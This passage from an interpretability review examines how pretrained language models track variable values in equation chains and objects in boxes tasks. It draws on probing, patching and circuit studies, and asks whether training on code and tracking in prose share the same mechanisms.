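They tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen, Llama and Yi series. Nearly all of them solved almost every problem in this way.

For every variable, token position and layer, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. No equation appeared in both sets. Let acc(t, ℓ, v) be the accuracy of the probe for variable v at position t and layer ℓ. They date the appearance of a value to

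t*(v) = min { t : max over ℓ of acc(t, ℓ, v) > 0.9 },

which is the first position where the probe at some layer is right more than 90 per cent of the time.

The table shows the best accuracy of any probe *before* Qwen2.5-7B starts writing, arranged by how many calculations each value requires.

| Problem | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `A=1+B, B=2; A=?` | B: 100 | A: 35.8 | | |
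| `A=2+3, B=1+A; B=?` | | A: 49.2 | B: 21.6 | |
| `A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?` | | B: 50.5 | A: 17.9 | |
| `A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=?` | | B: 47.7, C: 43.7 | A: 17.2 | |
| `A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=?` | | C: 50.6 | B: 22.6 | A: 18.1 |

Probes can read values stated in the problem, but before the model starts writing its solution, their accuracy on every calculated value is well below the 90 per cent threshold. As the model writes, probe accuracy passes that threshold for every value it needs, usually a few tokens before the digit appears in the text. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model calculates as it writes and that its written steps reflect its actual computation.

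Before the models start writing, the best probe accuracy for `A` in the third problem is exactly 17.8 per cent in five of the nine models, which is what one would expect if the probes always guessed the most common digit. So there is little sign at this stage of values that take two calculations. Accuracy is clearly higher for values that take only one, reaching 67.4 per cent for `B` in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the models seem to do some of the easiest calculations while reading.

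In the fourth problem, `C` is a distractor. Because probes recover it poorly throughout, the researchers suggest that the model avoids deriving values it doesn't need. Before the model starts writing, however, probes recover `C` almost as well as `B`, which the model does need. In the larger Qwen model they recover `C` slightly better, at 64.4 against 62.8 per cent. The model therefore seems to select which values to derive during writing and to treat both equations much alike until then, although it could have learned from the worked examples that the last equation never matters.

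### Patching the problem and the solution

Kudo and colleagues then used patching to find which parts of the text the model relies on. For a problem such as `A=2+B, B=1+3; A=?`, whose answer is 6, they replaced some activations with those from `A=1+B, B=2+4; A=?`, whose answer is 7. Each patch covered one equation and four layers. They left the written solution up to the token of interest unchanged and checked whether that token changed to match the other problem.

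In Qwen2.5-7B, patches to the original problem had almost no effect, while patches to the written solution often worked. The model depended mainly on the equation it was writing and the most recent earlier equation that contained what it needed. To write the 5 in `B=5`, it used the written copy of `B=2+3`. To write the 5 in `A=1+5`, it used `B=5`, and patching the written `B=2+3` made little difference, so the model was looking up the result it had written instead of calculating it again. In models outside the Qwen family, the original problem weakly influenced the value in `B=5`.

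So even if Qwen2.5-7B calculates `B` while reading the problem, it makes little use of that earlier result. This is unsurprising because the solution repeats every equation before solving it, so the model always has a copy nearby, and the patches leave the text of that copy unchanged. The experiment can't show whether the model would use an earlier result if it had no copy to work from.

### Lookup at the query, and how close this is to code

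The findings are evidence against the model building a complete running state or per-line record as it reads and using it later. They fit better with lookup at the query, where the model does most of the work after it sees the question. But a model that will write out its steps has little need to calculate anything in advance.

A variation on the experiment suggests that this expectation matters. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B problems like `A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?` again, but with worked examples that contained only the answer. Before the model wrote anything, the best probes found `B` in 69.1 per cent of cases instead of 50.5, and `A` in 40.8 per cent instead of 17.9. Only the format of the examples had changed, so the model apparently calculates more in advance when it can't rely on writing. It answered 77.8 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent when it could write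 `B=5` before `A=6`. The positions before the answer include the question itself, so the extra calculation may also have happened there, which would again be lookup at the query.

Wu and colleagues' small transformer resolved chains of two and three hops before it reached the question, but it could not write out intermediate values. The pretrained models in Kudo and colleagues' study were able to do so, which is simpler than resolving the whole chain internally before the question.

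Like code, the equations have named variables, references from one variable to another, and distractors, but most of the problems refer to a variable before giving its value. Python would stop with an error at `A=1+B` if `B` had no value yet. The model also can't record the value of `A` at that line, because a position can't draw on later text. The equations in `A=2+3, B=1+A; B=?` are in the order a program would use, so the model could have resolved each one as it read it. Even there, the best probe before the model began writing found the value of `B` in only 21.6 per cent of cases.

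Every problem at a given level also follows the same template, with the same kind of equation in the same place, whereas programs vary in structure. No variable changes its value, because the researchers excluded cases such as `A=1+2, A=B+2`. The model therefore never had to determine which of a variable's values was current, in the problem or in its own written steps.

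## How models track entities in prose

The variables in Kudo and colleagues' problems never change value, but in most stories people and objects move. *Entity tracking* means following such changes, and researchers often study it with a task about objects in boxes. The boxes correspond to variables and the objects to values, although a box can hold several objects or none. Experiments with this task provide the most detailed evidence so far on how pretrained models handle changes of state.

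### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced the task. A text describes what is in seven boxes, lists operations that change this, and ends with a question about one box. Here is an example with only four boxes:

```
The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1,
the jar and the clock are in Box 2, the book is in Box 3.
Remove the jar from Box 2.
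Put the watch into Box 1.
Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1.
Box 1 contains the
```

| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description | apple | peach | jar, clock | book |
| Remove | apple | peach | clock | book |
| Put | apple | peach, watch | clock | book |
| Move | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock | book |

The correct answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. A question about Box 3 would be trivial because no operation affects that box, so the model can copy "book" from the description.

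Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) argued in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* that a model's activations hold an updated state of the entities in a text, since linear probes could read it. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), later work showed that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases. Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3 and Flan-T5 failed on their own task and only GPT-3.5 models succeeded. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) investigated whether training on code might explain this result.

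Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that such formulaic texts make models look worse than they are. They wrote short stories in which people carry objects from place to place, and asked where an object ends up. Human readers chose the right place 79.3 per cent of the time. Pythia models reached this level at 410 million parameters, and the largest, with 12 billion, scored 89.6 per cent. But a model's answer counted as right if it gave the correct place a higher probability than a wrong one. When Pythia models had to produce the place, they did no better than chance. Models could also take a shortcut in these stories, since picking the last place mentioned with the object should usually work. That rule doesn't solve the boxes task, which asks what a box contains.

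### Binding IDs and lookbacks

Before a model can track a change, it has to represent which object is in which box to begin with. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this kind of binding with short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's. The model then has to say which city Bob lives in. In LLaMA-30B, they found that both members of a pair carry the same abstract tag, which they call a *binding ID*. The vector at the name of country a in pair k is approximately

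Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) the pair. The vector at the person's name is a similar sum, with its own tag for pair k. To answer, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags, b(1) − b(0), by averaging over many texts, then added it to the vector for France and subtracted it from the one for Thailand. The share of answers that agreed with the original text fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the tags on the people's names as well restored it to at least 97 per cent, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Tags taken from a task about coloured shapes also worked here, giving 71 per cent accuracy for three pairs, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They also found a question-answering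 task for which the model used a different mechanism.

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) describes a *lookback* mechanism that a model uses to retrieve the answer. As *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) summarises it, a later token holds a pointer that matches an address at an earlier token. The model attends to the earlier token and copies its content, the payload. In the example, the pointer and the address would be the tag of the second pair, and the payload would be Thailand.

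The tags mainly reflect the order in which the pairs appear, and order is an unreliable guide in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that retrieval by position works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a text but becomes imprecise in the middle. Models supplement it with a lexical mechanism, which uses the other member of the pair, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item being retrieved. Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three pairs per text, so they would hardly have seen this problem. They found that moving the vectors to other token positions barely changed the answers, which is compatible with tags based on order because the tag is already in the vector before the researchers move it.

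### Probing for the contents of every box

None of this requires the model to change an existing binding. Tang and colleagues studied such changes using the boxes task with put, remove and move operations. Most of their results come from CodeLlama-13B, but they also tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

They first looked for a running state at the last token, "the" in "Box 1 contains the". There were 100 possible objects and a separate probe for each. The table shows the probes' accuracy on objects that the text mentions:

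| Probe | What it has to decide | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which of the seven boxes holds the object, if any | Below 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Local | Whether the object is in the queried box | Near 0.9 | 0.5 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers information about one box when the question names it, rather than keeping a record of all seven. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

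The accuracy of the local probes overstates how well they work. Only about one in seven of the mentioned objects is in the queried box, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right roughly 85 per cent of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. The local probes found 63 per cent of the objects that were in the queried box, while a probe that always answered "no" would find none. Of the objects the local probes placed in that box, 57 per cent were there.

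The global probes did better than chance, but the model doesn't need to keep an inventory for this to happen either. A probe that correctly placed the objects in the queried box and guessed the rest would score about 1/7 + 6/7 × 0.12, or 25 per cent.

A running state could also appear before the question, for instance at the full stop after the last operation. The researchers tried that position and the other tokens of the question, and got the best results at the token "the".

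They then tested whether the models keep something like a per-line record. In the example, the last operation ends with "Box 1", and a model that updates its records while reading could store the box's new contents there. Probes at such tokens found 29 per cent of the objects in the box in CodeLlama-13B and 51 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. Of the objects the probes placed in the box, only 13 and 15 per cent respectively were really there. But this test covered only the last layer, which in the middle of a text mainly serves to predict the next word. The researchers' own probes for removed objects worked best around layers 5 to 10, so the test could have missed a record in the middle layers. In a further test, probes at the same tokens classified every pair of an object and a box mentioned so far as absent, present or removed. They were right about a third of the time, about what guessing would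 achieve, which again counts against a running state.

A more general problem is that the models performed the task poorly. Excluding empty boxes, CodeLlama-13B named exactly the right objects in only 12.6 per cent of texts with one operation on the queried box. Llama-3.1-70B was right in 91.3 per cent of cases after two worked examples but 28.8 per cent without them. These two figures include empty boxes, which probably account for many of the errors without examples. The probes used texts without worked examples. Kudo and colleagues found that the form of the examples changes how much a model calculates in advance, so the larger model might represent more when the prompt enables it to solve the task.

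### Applying the operations layer by layer

A model that works out a box's contents only after reading the question could still apply the operations in order as its layers process the last token. For Box 1, it would start with the peach, add the watch and then add the apple. Tang and colleagues trained separate probes for each stage, using texts for which the model had answered correctly. If the model applied the operations in order, probes for the earlier contents should do best in earlier layers.

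They found no such sequence. Probes for earlier contents were less accurate than those for the final contents but did best at around the same layers. This pattern would be expected if the model combined all operations at once, because the earlier contents partly overlap with the final ones. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The transformers that Li and colleagues trained on permutations instead compose updates over several layers.

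The researchers think the difference arises because each operation names the object it affects. The order of operations also matters much less here than in permutations. The final contents of Box 1 are the objects it started with, plus those that arrived, minus those that left. A model can collect these in any order unless two operations affect the same object. The result therefore shows that these models don't work through the operations in order on a task that seldom requires it.

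### How a model adds an object

To find out how the watch gets into the answer, Tang and colleagues used *path patching*, which replaces the output of one attention head and measures the effect along a chosen route through the model. They searched backwards from the answer and found four groups of heads. Information flows through them as follows:

1. At "Box 1" in the put sentence, heads in early layers attend to the sentence and record the watch's place in the order of objects.
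2. At "Box 1" in the question, heads in middle layers attend to the earlier "Box 1" and copy that place.
3. At the last token, other heads in middle layers fetch the place from the question.
4. Heads in later layers use it to attend to the word "watch" and raise its score.

This is a lookback, and the peach from the description reaches the answer the same way. The model uses many of the same heads for both objects in steps 3 and 4, but mostly different ones in steps 1 and 2. Yet the model still worked well when the researchers swapped the step 1 heads between the two routes, so these heads seem to serve the same function.

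A patching experiment confirmed that the heads pass on an object's position in the text rather than the object itself. The original text describes an apple in Box 1 and a jade in Box 2, then adds a map to Box 3 and a photo to Box 1, so the right answer for Box 1 is the apple and the photo. Another text uses different objects, and its right answer is the second object in the description and the first one added. The researchers copied activations at the last token from the run on the other text into the run on the original. This shifted the model's predictions towards the jade and the map, which hold those positions in the original text but aren't in Box 1.

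The model can treat a put sentence as one more line of the description, without updating anything. But it often fails to combine the added objects with the original ones. In texts with one put operation, CodeLlama-13B gave the complete answer 19 per cent of the time and usually named only one of these groups. The first object it named was right in 91 per cent of cases, and the circuit explains only how the model chooses this first object.

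### A removal that affects every box

Removal is harder to trace because the model has to leave a word out. Tang and colleagues compared the scores of objects with and without a removal sentence in the text. In CodeLlama-13B, the removal sentence raised the scores of most objects but the removed object's score least, so it fell behind the others. The same happened, more weakly, when the sentence removed the object from a box that the question wasn't about. Removal therefore seems to apply partly to the object regardless of which box it was in.

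Researchers looked for a "remove tag" with probes that classify each pair of an object and a box as absent, present or removed. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the jar's removal from Box 2 at both "jar" and "2". The signal at the box number weakened as the number of operations grew, while the signal at the object remained steady.

To test which of the two signals the model uses, the researchers erased them by replacing the vector h with h − Ph, where P projects onto the directions that the probe reads. Erasing the signal at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again. Erasing it at the box number had no effect, even across many layers at once. A probe can therefore read information at the box number that the model apparently doesn't use for removal. The signal it does use is attached to the object, not to a particular box.

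Added objects show the reverse pattern. Erasing the "present" signal at the box number removed the object from the answer and left the other objects in place, while erasing it at the object often disturbed the rest of the answer. A move combines both patterns, with a remove tag on the object and a "present" signal on the new box.

### Three failures that follow from the tag

In the original task, each object occurs only once, so removing it from every box gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where doing so should give a wrong answer. The table shows, as percentages, how often the models wrongly left the object out and how often erasing the tag in the best layer brought it back.

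| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Brought back, CodeLlama-13B | Brought back, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0 | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

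The pill example is the fairest test because its text is unambiguous. A sentence that removes a hat from a box with no hat in it looks like a mistake, and a human reader might also conclude that the hat is gone. CodeLlama-13B often leaves out objects even when no sentence removes them, and the researchers don't report how often it would omit the pill without the removal sentence. But erasing the tag restored the pill to the model's answer in almost three quarters of the failures, so the tag probably causes many of them.

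The prediction failed in the last situation for the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which left the peach out in only 1 per cent of texts. That is about three texts, too few for a meaningful repair rate. To get this right, a model has to account for the put sentence coming after the removal, so Llama-3.1-70B must be sensitive to order in some way that the tag doesn't explain. CodeLlama-13B had trouble with order, and erasing the tag helped it little.

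How the model gets from the tag to the answer is still not fully known. To test whether removal works through places in the text, as adding does, the researchers patched the whole removal sentence. This had the expected effect in only about 15 per cent of cases.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Put, remove and move sentences all name the object, which makes it easy to collect the right words at the end. A swap names only the boxes:

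```
Box R holds the rabbit, Box S holds the sock and Box T holds the toy.
Swap the contents of Box R and Box S.
```

If the question is about Box R, the answer is the sock, although no sentence mentions the sock together with Box R. Oh and Demberg tested two hypotheses about how models get there. Under *global state update*, the model represents the new contents of all boxes as soon as it has read the swap. Under *retrieval conditioned rebinding*, the original bindings stay as they are, and the swap only redirects the search when the model retrieves the answer. If the three pairs have the binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, the swap is the mapping

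ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2.

Box R has ID 0, so the model looks for the object with the ID ρ(0) = 1 and finds the sock.

To follow the flow of information, the researchers made pairs of texts that differed in one element, such as "sock" instead of "cup", and patched one position and layer at a time. In the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, information about the object went directly from the word "sock" in the description to the last token. It did not pass through the swap sentence, as it would have if the model had stored the new contents there. Information about which boxes were involved took effect mainly from the swap sentence onwards and reached the last token through the question.

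Patching at the last token, the colon before the answer, had a stronger effect than patching at the full stop after the swap, as any explanation would lead us to expect. The effect at the full stop was limited to one box, whereas a complete updated state should have changed the answers for all boxes whose contents differed. The full stop therefore seems to contain information about the swap but not an updated list of what every box contains.

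### A circuit of 38 heads

Oh and Demberg used path patching to find a small set of attention heads that do most of this tracking in Gemma-2-9B. One head carries information about the boxes along the swap sentence. Heads called position updaters then use this information to attend to the right earlier box. At the last token, heads called dereferencers read the resulting binding information, and answer retrievers use it to attend to the object and raise its score.

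The circuit has 38 of the model's 672 heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, the circuit still chose the right object 89 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads reached 34 per cent, about the same as guessing among three objects. However, the circuit favoured the right object less strongly than the full model did, with an average lead of 2.76 points instead of 8.87.

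One experiment tested what the groups of heads do by transferring only their attention weights at the last token from one run to another. In one pair of texts, the sought object was in a different place in each text. Transferring the dereferencers' weights raised the score of the object that the original text had in the other text's place by 6.79 points. In another pair, the place was the same but the objects differed, and the transfer raised the score of the other text's object by only 0.26 points. So these heads determine which place the model attends to, not which word it finds there.

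The other three models have comparable circuits:

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

### Gemma and Llama

An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at every earlier one. If the dereferencers compare binding IDs, changing the ID in the query or swapping the IDs in the keys should redirect their attention. Making both changes together should have no effect, because the query then matches its original key again.

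Oh and Demberg estimated the direction for each ID and made these changes. The table shows how much attention moved towards the other pair, measured as the change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two. A value of 2.66 means that the ratio became about 14 times as large.

| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
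| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The researchers conclude that Gemma models match IDs between queries and keys, while Llama models rely mostly on the keys. The pattern is clear in Gemma-2-9B, but the effects are about a tenth as large in Gemma-3-12B. Changing the query in Gemma-3-12B switched which pair received the most attention in only 4 per cent of texts, compared with 8 per cent for a change in a random direction. The study tested only two models per family, so the difference between families could be a peculiarity of Gemma-2-9B. The method also assumes that each ID corresponds to a fixed direction, so a model that encodes IDs in another way would show weak effects even if it compared them.

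### Lookup with some preparation

Both studies suggest that information about each object stays where the text mentions it, and that the model looks up the right objects after reading the question. But the models also do some of the work while reading. When the text describes a removal, they tag the removed object, and when it describes a swap, they store information about the boxes in that sentence. This information describes the operation, and the experiments found no sign that the models also store the resulting contents of the boxes.

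This distinction is hard to test with a single swap, because a record that Box R now has the contents of Box S's original pair is both a resolved pointer and a restatement of the sentence. Two linked swaps would separate the possibilities. Suppose the text next swaps Boxes S and T, so that the rabbit ends up in Box T. A model that only stores the operations has to trace T back to S and S back to R after the question. A model that resolves pointers as it reads could already have linked T to R's original pair. Oh and Demberg added a second swap in a five-box test and obtained similar results, but that swap was a distractor, so the model didn't have to combine the two.

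Tang and colleagues' global probes could also have missed a state stored in a different form. The probes test for a link between a particular object, such as the apple, and a numbered box, but the circuits for adding objects pass on positions in the text instead of the objects themselves. If a model stored its inventory as "the first object is now in the second box", a linear probe for the apple could fail even though the inventory was complete. Patching doesn't require researchers to guess the form in advance, and Oh and Demberg's patches revealed no complete inventory either. However, their texts had only one swap that mattered, and their largest model had 12 billion parameters.

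## Whether code and prose share the same tracking machinery

CodeLlama-13B, the model in which Tang and colleagues traced most of their box circuits, is a general language model further trained on code. If such training also makes a model better at following objects in prose, tracking in code and in prose may depend on the same components. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that models might also use the methods found in permutation tasks for language, code and games. The evidence comes from tests of whether training on code improves tracking in prose and from comparisons of the components each task uses.

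### Training on code, testing on prose

GPT-3.5 models succeeded at the boxes task, but GPT-3 did not. Kim and Schuster suspected that the GPT-3.5 models' training on code explained the difference, but OpenAI had published too little about its training data for anyone to check. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* therefore compares pairs of open models, each consisting of an original model and a version trained further on code.

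Each model read two worked examples, then a description of seven boxes and one to twelve operations on them, and stated what each box contained. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal grouped the answers by how many operations had affected a box, which separated out the trivial cases where no operation had. They also compared the models with a demanding baseline that picked up to three objects at random from those mentioned in the same clause as the box.

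| Base model | Gain from further training on code |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | Slight, mostly with no operation or one; no better than the baseline after any operation |
| Llama 2, 13B | Clear, including boxes with no operation |
| Llama 2, 70B | Clear after one or more operations; already near the maximum without any |
| DeepSeek, 7B | Clear after one or more operations |
| Gemma, 8B | Slight, with one or two operations; no better than the baseline after more than two |

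Size seems to matter in the Llama 2 series. The amount of code may matter too, since DeepSeek-Coder was trained on two trillion tokens of it and Code Llama on 500 billion, though the two models also differ in other ways.

Further training on mathematics helped much less. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama with added mathematics training, was correct on 47.9 per cent of boxes after one or more operations, compared with 45.5 per cent for Code Llama. A version of Mistral trained on worked mathematics problems usually did worse than the original. Alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and hold conversations, improved most of the base models a little but didn't consistently help those already trained on code. The best model had both code training and alignment tuning, and was correct on only 64.9 per cent of these boxes.

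These results leave at least three explanations open. Predicting code may give a model practice in tracking, as Kim and Schuster had proposed, because correct code depends on the current values of variables. The benefit may instead come from structured text in general, since both code and the boxes task repeat names exactly and follow rigid patterns. Or the models may have benefited from training on hundreds of billions of additional tokens of any kind, which the comparison can't rule out because no base model received the same amount of additional prose.

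The mathematics results are only weak evidence against the second explanation, because some of the datasets were tiny compared with the code, and the models trained on the larger ones had already been trained on code. A better experiment would continue training three copies of one base model on equal numbers of tokens of prose, ordinary code, and code with the variable names shuffled within each program. Shuffled code looks much like the original, but following its variables no longer gives the right values. If only ordinary code helped, practice in tracking variables would be the most likely reason.

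All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers now routinely train general models on code, so base models trained without it are harder to find. Training on more code doesn't always improve performance, even on tests that use code, as Chen and colleagues showed by comparing the two Qwen2.5-7B models.

A later test on prose also makes code seem less essential. Drożdż and Heilbron found that Pythia-410M matched human readers on short stories, though it was trained on only 300 billion tokens, mostly natural language. Its accuracy stayed within three percentage points when they replaced familiar objects with invented words such as "gallel", so it wasn't just relying on where a key or a book usually goes. They ask whether training on code helps entity tracking itself or only program-like tasks such as the boxes task. But their test was easier, and they acknowledge that they can't isolate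 the contribution of the code in Pythia's training data.

### The same problem as text and as code

Another approach is to keep the same model and change the form of the problem. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, had GPT-3.5 and two smaller models translate questions about rules into code. A fact about a widow's claim might become `husband_pass_away = True`, and a condition in the rules becomes an `if` statement. The original text stays in the prompt as comments. The model then reads the code, without running it, and answers in English.

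The code version did better in 11 of 15 comparisons. The largest gains came on puzzles with several reasoning steps, where GPT-3.5's score rose from 27.8 to 50.3 on the hardest set. To find out whether tracking was responsible, the researchers interrupted GPT-3.5 after every step of its written reasoning and asked whether each key fact was true or, if the prompt was code, what value the corresponding variable had. On problems the model went on to solve, it got 39 to 71 per cent of these questions wrong with text and 4 to 15 per cent with code.

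Puerto and colleagues conclude that code improves the tracking of variables, but the gap between code and text prompts is suspiciously large. A model that had lost track of 71 per cent of the key facts would hardly keep solving the problems. On that set of questions, the model even made more of these errors when its final answer was right than when it was wrong. The text questions may have been harder to answer in the expected form. A code prompt can also state a variable's value outright, so the model may only have had to read it off.

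The comparison also mixes code with prose, because the code included comments. Removing them lowered scores by 5 to 17 points, so the model was using both forms together. The study shows that the form of a problem affects the answers, but it can't show whether the model processes code and prose with different components.

### Ten components that fetch a variable's value

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that retrieve variables in simple arithmetic, excluding those that do the addition. For example, to complete `x + y =` when `x` is 51 and `y` is 30, the model has to bring the 51 to the last token before it can add.

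They set two requirements for patching these components at the last token:

- If the other run has `x` as 42, the answer should change from 81 to 72.
- If the other run has `x - y` instead of `x + y`, the answer should stay at 81.

A component that carries the finished result meets the first requirement but fails the second, because it would bring over the 21 from the subtraction.

Testing every combination of the model's 1,640 attention heads and feed-forward blocks would be impossible, so the researchers learned the selection by gradient descent. Each component gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

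w · v + (1 − w) · v′,

where v is its output in the current run and v′ its output in the other one. A weight of 0 patches the component fully. Training adjusts the weights to meet the requirements, with a penalty that favours patching few components, and the researchers finally round each weight to 0 or 1.

Training used 90 addition and subtraction problems, and testing used 90 others, counting only the first digit of each answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that met each requirement.

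| Components patched | New value changes the answer | New operation leaves it alone | New value, multiplication | New operation, addition and multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 91 | 11 | 93 |
| Ten, chosen by the first requirement only | 93 | 11 | 82 | 13 |
| Ten, chosen by both requirements | 84 | 82 | 84 | 91 |

With both requirements, the method selected nine attention heads, all in layers 11 to 19 of 40, and one feed-forward block. With only the first requirement, it selected ten feed-forward blocks, mostly in later layers, which probably carry the finished result. The nine heads and one block worked equally well for multiplication, which wasn't in the training problems, so the model seems to fetch a variable's value the same way whatever operation it then performs.

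This is sharing between arithmetic operations, not between code and prose. Each problem needs only one hop, and no variable changes value. Like patching in general, the method misses components that only pass on *where* the value of `x` is, if that location is the same in both runs.

### A box circuit before and after arithmetic training

That blind spot matters because Tang and colleagues found that box circuits pass on places in the text. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the arithmetic study, had reported the same for a simpler version of the boxes task. Its texts had seven boxes and no operations. Each text named the object before the box ("The apple is in Box F"), but the question named the box first, so the model couldn't answer by finding an identical phrase and copying what followed.

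They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, in four groups that divide the task in the same way that Tang and colleagues later traced for added objects. They then kept these heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, made by them or by other developers, and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model (%) | 72 heads alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
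| Llama-7B | nothing | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, small set of added weights | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Guessing among the boxes would give 14 per cent accuracy, and random sets of heads gave about zero. The original circuit therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of the two arithmetic models' accuracy. Those models' own circuits had 175 heads and roughly contained the original 72.

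Prakash and colleagues tested what had improved by giving Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same text and copying outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's level. Copying those of the heads that transmit the object's position also helped considerably. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

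Arithmetic expressions contain no objects in boxes, so the gain shows that a model can get better at finding objects without practice in tracking them. The circuit's survival is less surprising, because the fine-tuned models started from Llama-7B's weights, and replacing heads that already worked would have brought little benefit. Training on hundreds of billions of tokens of code could change a model more. Applying the same copying method to Llama 2 and Code Llama could test this.

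The gain also depends on the form of the task. When Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal tested FLoat on the original boxes task, it scored 89.3 per cent on boxes with no operations, compared with 97.9 per cent for Llama-7B. After one or more operations, the scores were 5.9 and 4.3 per cent, neither better than the baseline. Arithmetic training therefore seems to have helped the model find an object when the wording was unfamiliar, but not follow changes.

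Although the two circuit studies share researchers and a method, their results can't be compared head by head, because one used the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and the other the 7-billion version. Head 18.11 in one model doesn't correspond to head 18.11 in the other. The studies therefore don't show whether the heads that retrieve a variable's value would also retrieve the contents of a box.

### Where the two tasks differ

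Even if a model uses the same components for code and prose, it can't treat them exactly alike. The table compares straightforward cases of each. Its last column contains inferences from the mechanisms researchers have found in prose, not experimental results.

| Difference | Code | Prose | What a shared mechanism would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting or adding | `b = 3` replaces the old value | A box keeps its contents when someone adds an object | Get the first assignment right, but retrieve old values after a second |
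| Copying or moving | `q = b` leaves `b` as it was | Moving an apple takes it out of its old box | Get the destination right and the source wrong |
| Exact names or descriptions | `total` is always `total` | "The vintage drawer" becomes "the drawer" or "it" | Handle repeated labels, but miss rewordings if it only matches identical words |
| Fixed or implied order | The language determines which line runs when | A story can mention an earlier event later | Handle events told in sequence, but fail on flashbacks |

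The first difference is probably the most serious. In prose, CodeLlama-13B can collect every object that the text links to Box 1 and leave out only those that the text explicitly removes. In code, if `b` is 8, the line `b = 3` removes the 8 without mentioning it. A model that used the prose method would collect both values for `b`, with no tag marking the 8 as removed. It would need an extra rule, such as preferring the latest assignment, to get the right answer.

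Explicit deletion is closer to the prose task. In Python, `del b` deletes a variable, and the program can create it again:

```
b = 8
c = 8
del b
b = 3
```

The removal tag that Tang and colleagues found in prose attaches to the word for the removed thing, which here would be `b`. If the model handled `del` with that tag, it could still give the value of `b` as 3, because the tag would suppress the name and not the number. But if asked which variables exist, it would list `c` and leave out `b`. CodeLlama-13B often made the matching mistake with the peach that returned in another box, but Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, so the larger model would probably list both names.

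The tag might instead attach to the 8, because `b` held that value. The model could then fail to give 8 as the value of `c`, just as both models sometimes failed to account for a second pill after a text described the removal of the first.

Assigning `q = b` copies a value and leaves `b` unchanged, whereas the model marks a moved apple as removed from its old box and present in the new one. If the model treated the assignment as a move, it would get `q` right but might mark `b` as having no value. If it treated a move as a copy, it would place the apple in both boxes. The line `q = b` doesn't mention the value, so it is more like the sentence that swaps two boxes. A model could handle it by redirecting the search for `q` to `b`, as the swap circuit does, but it would have to find the value `b` had at that line, not a later one.

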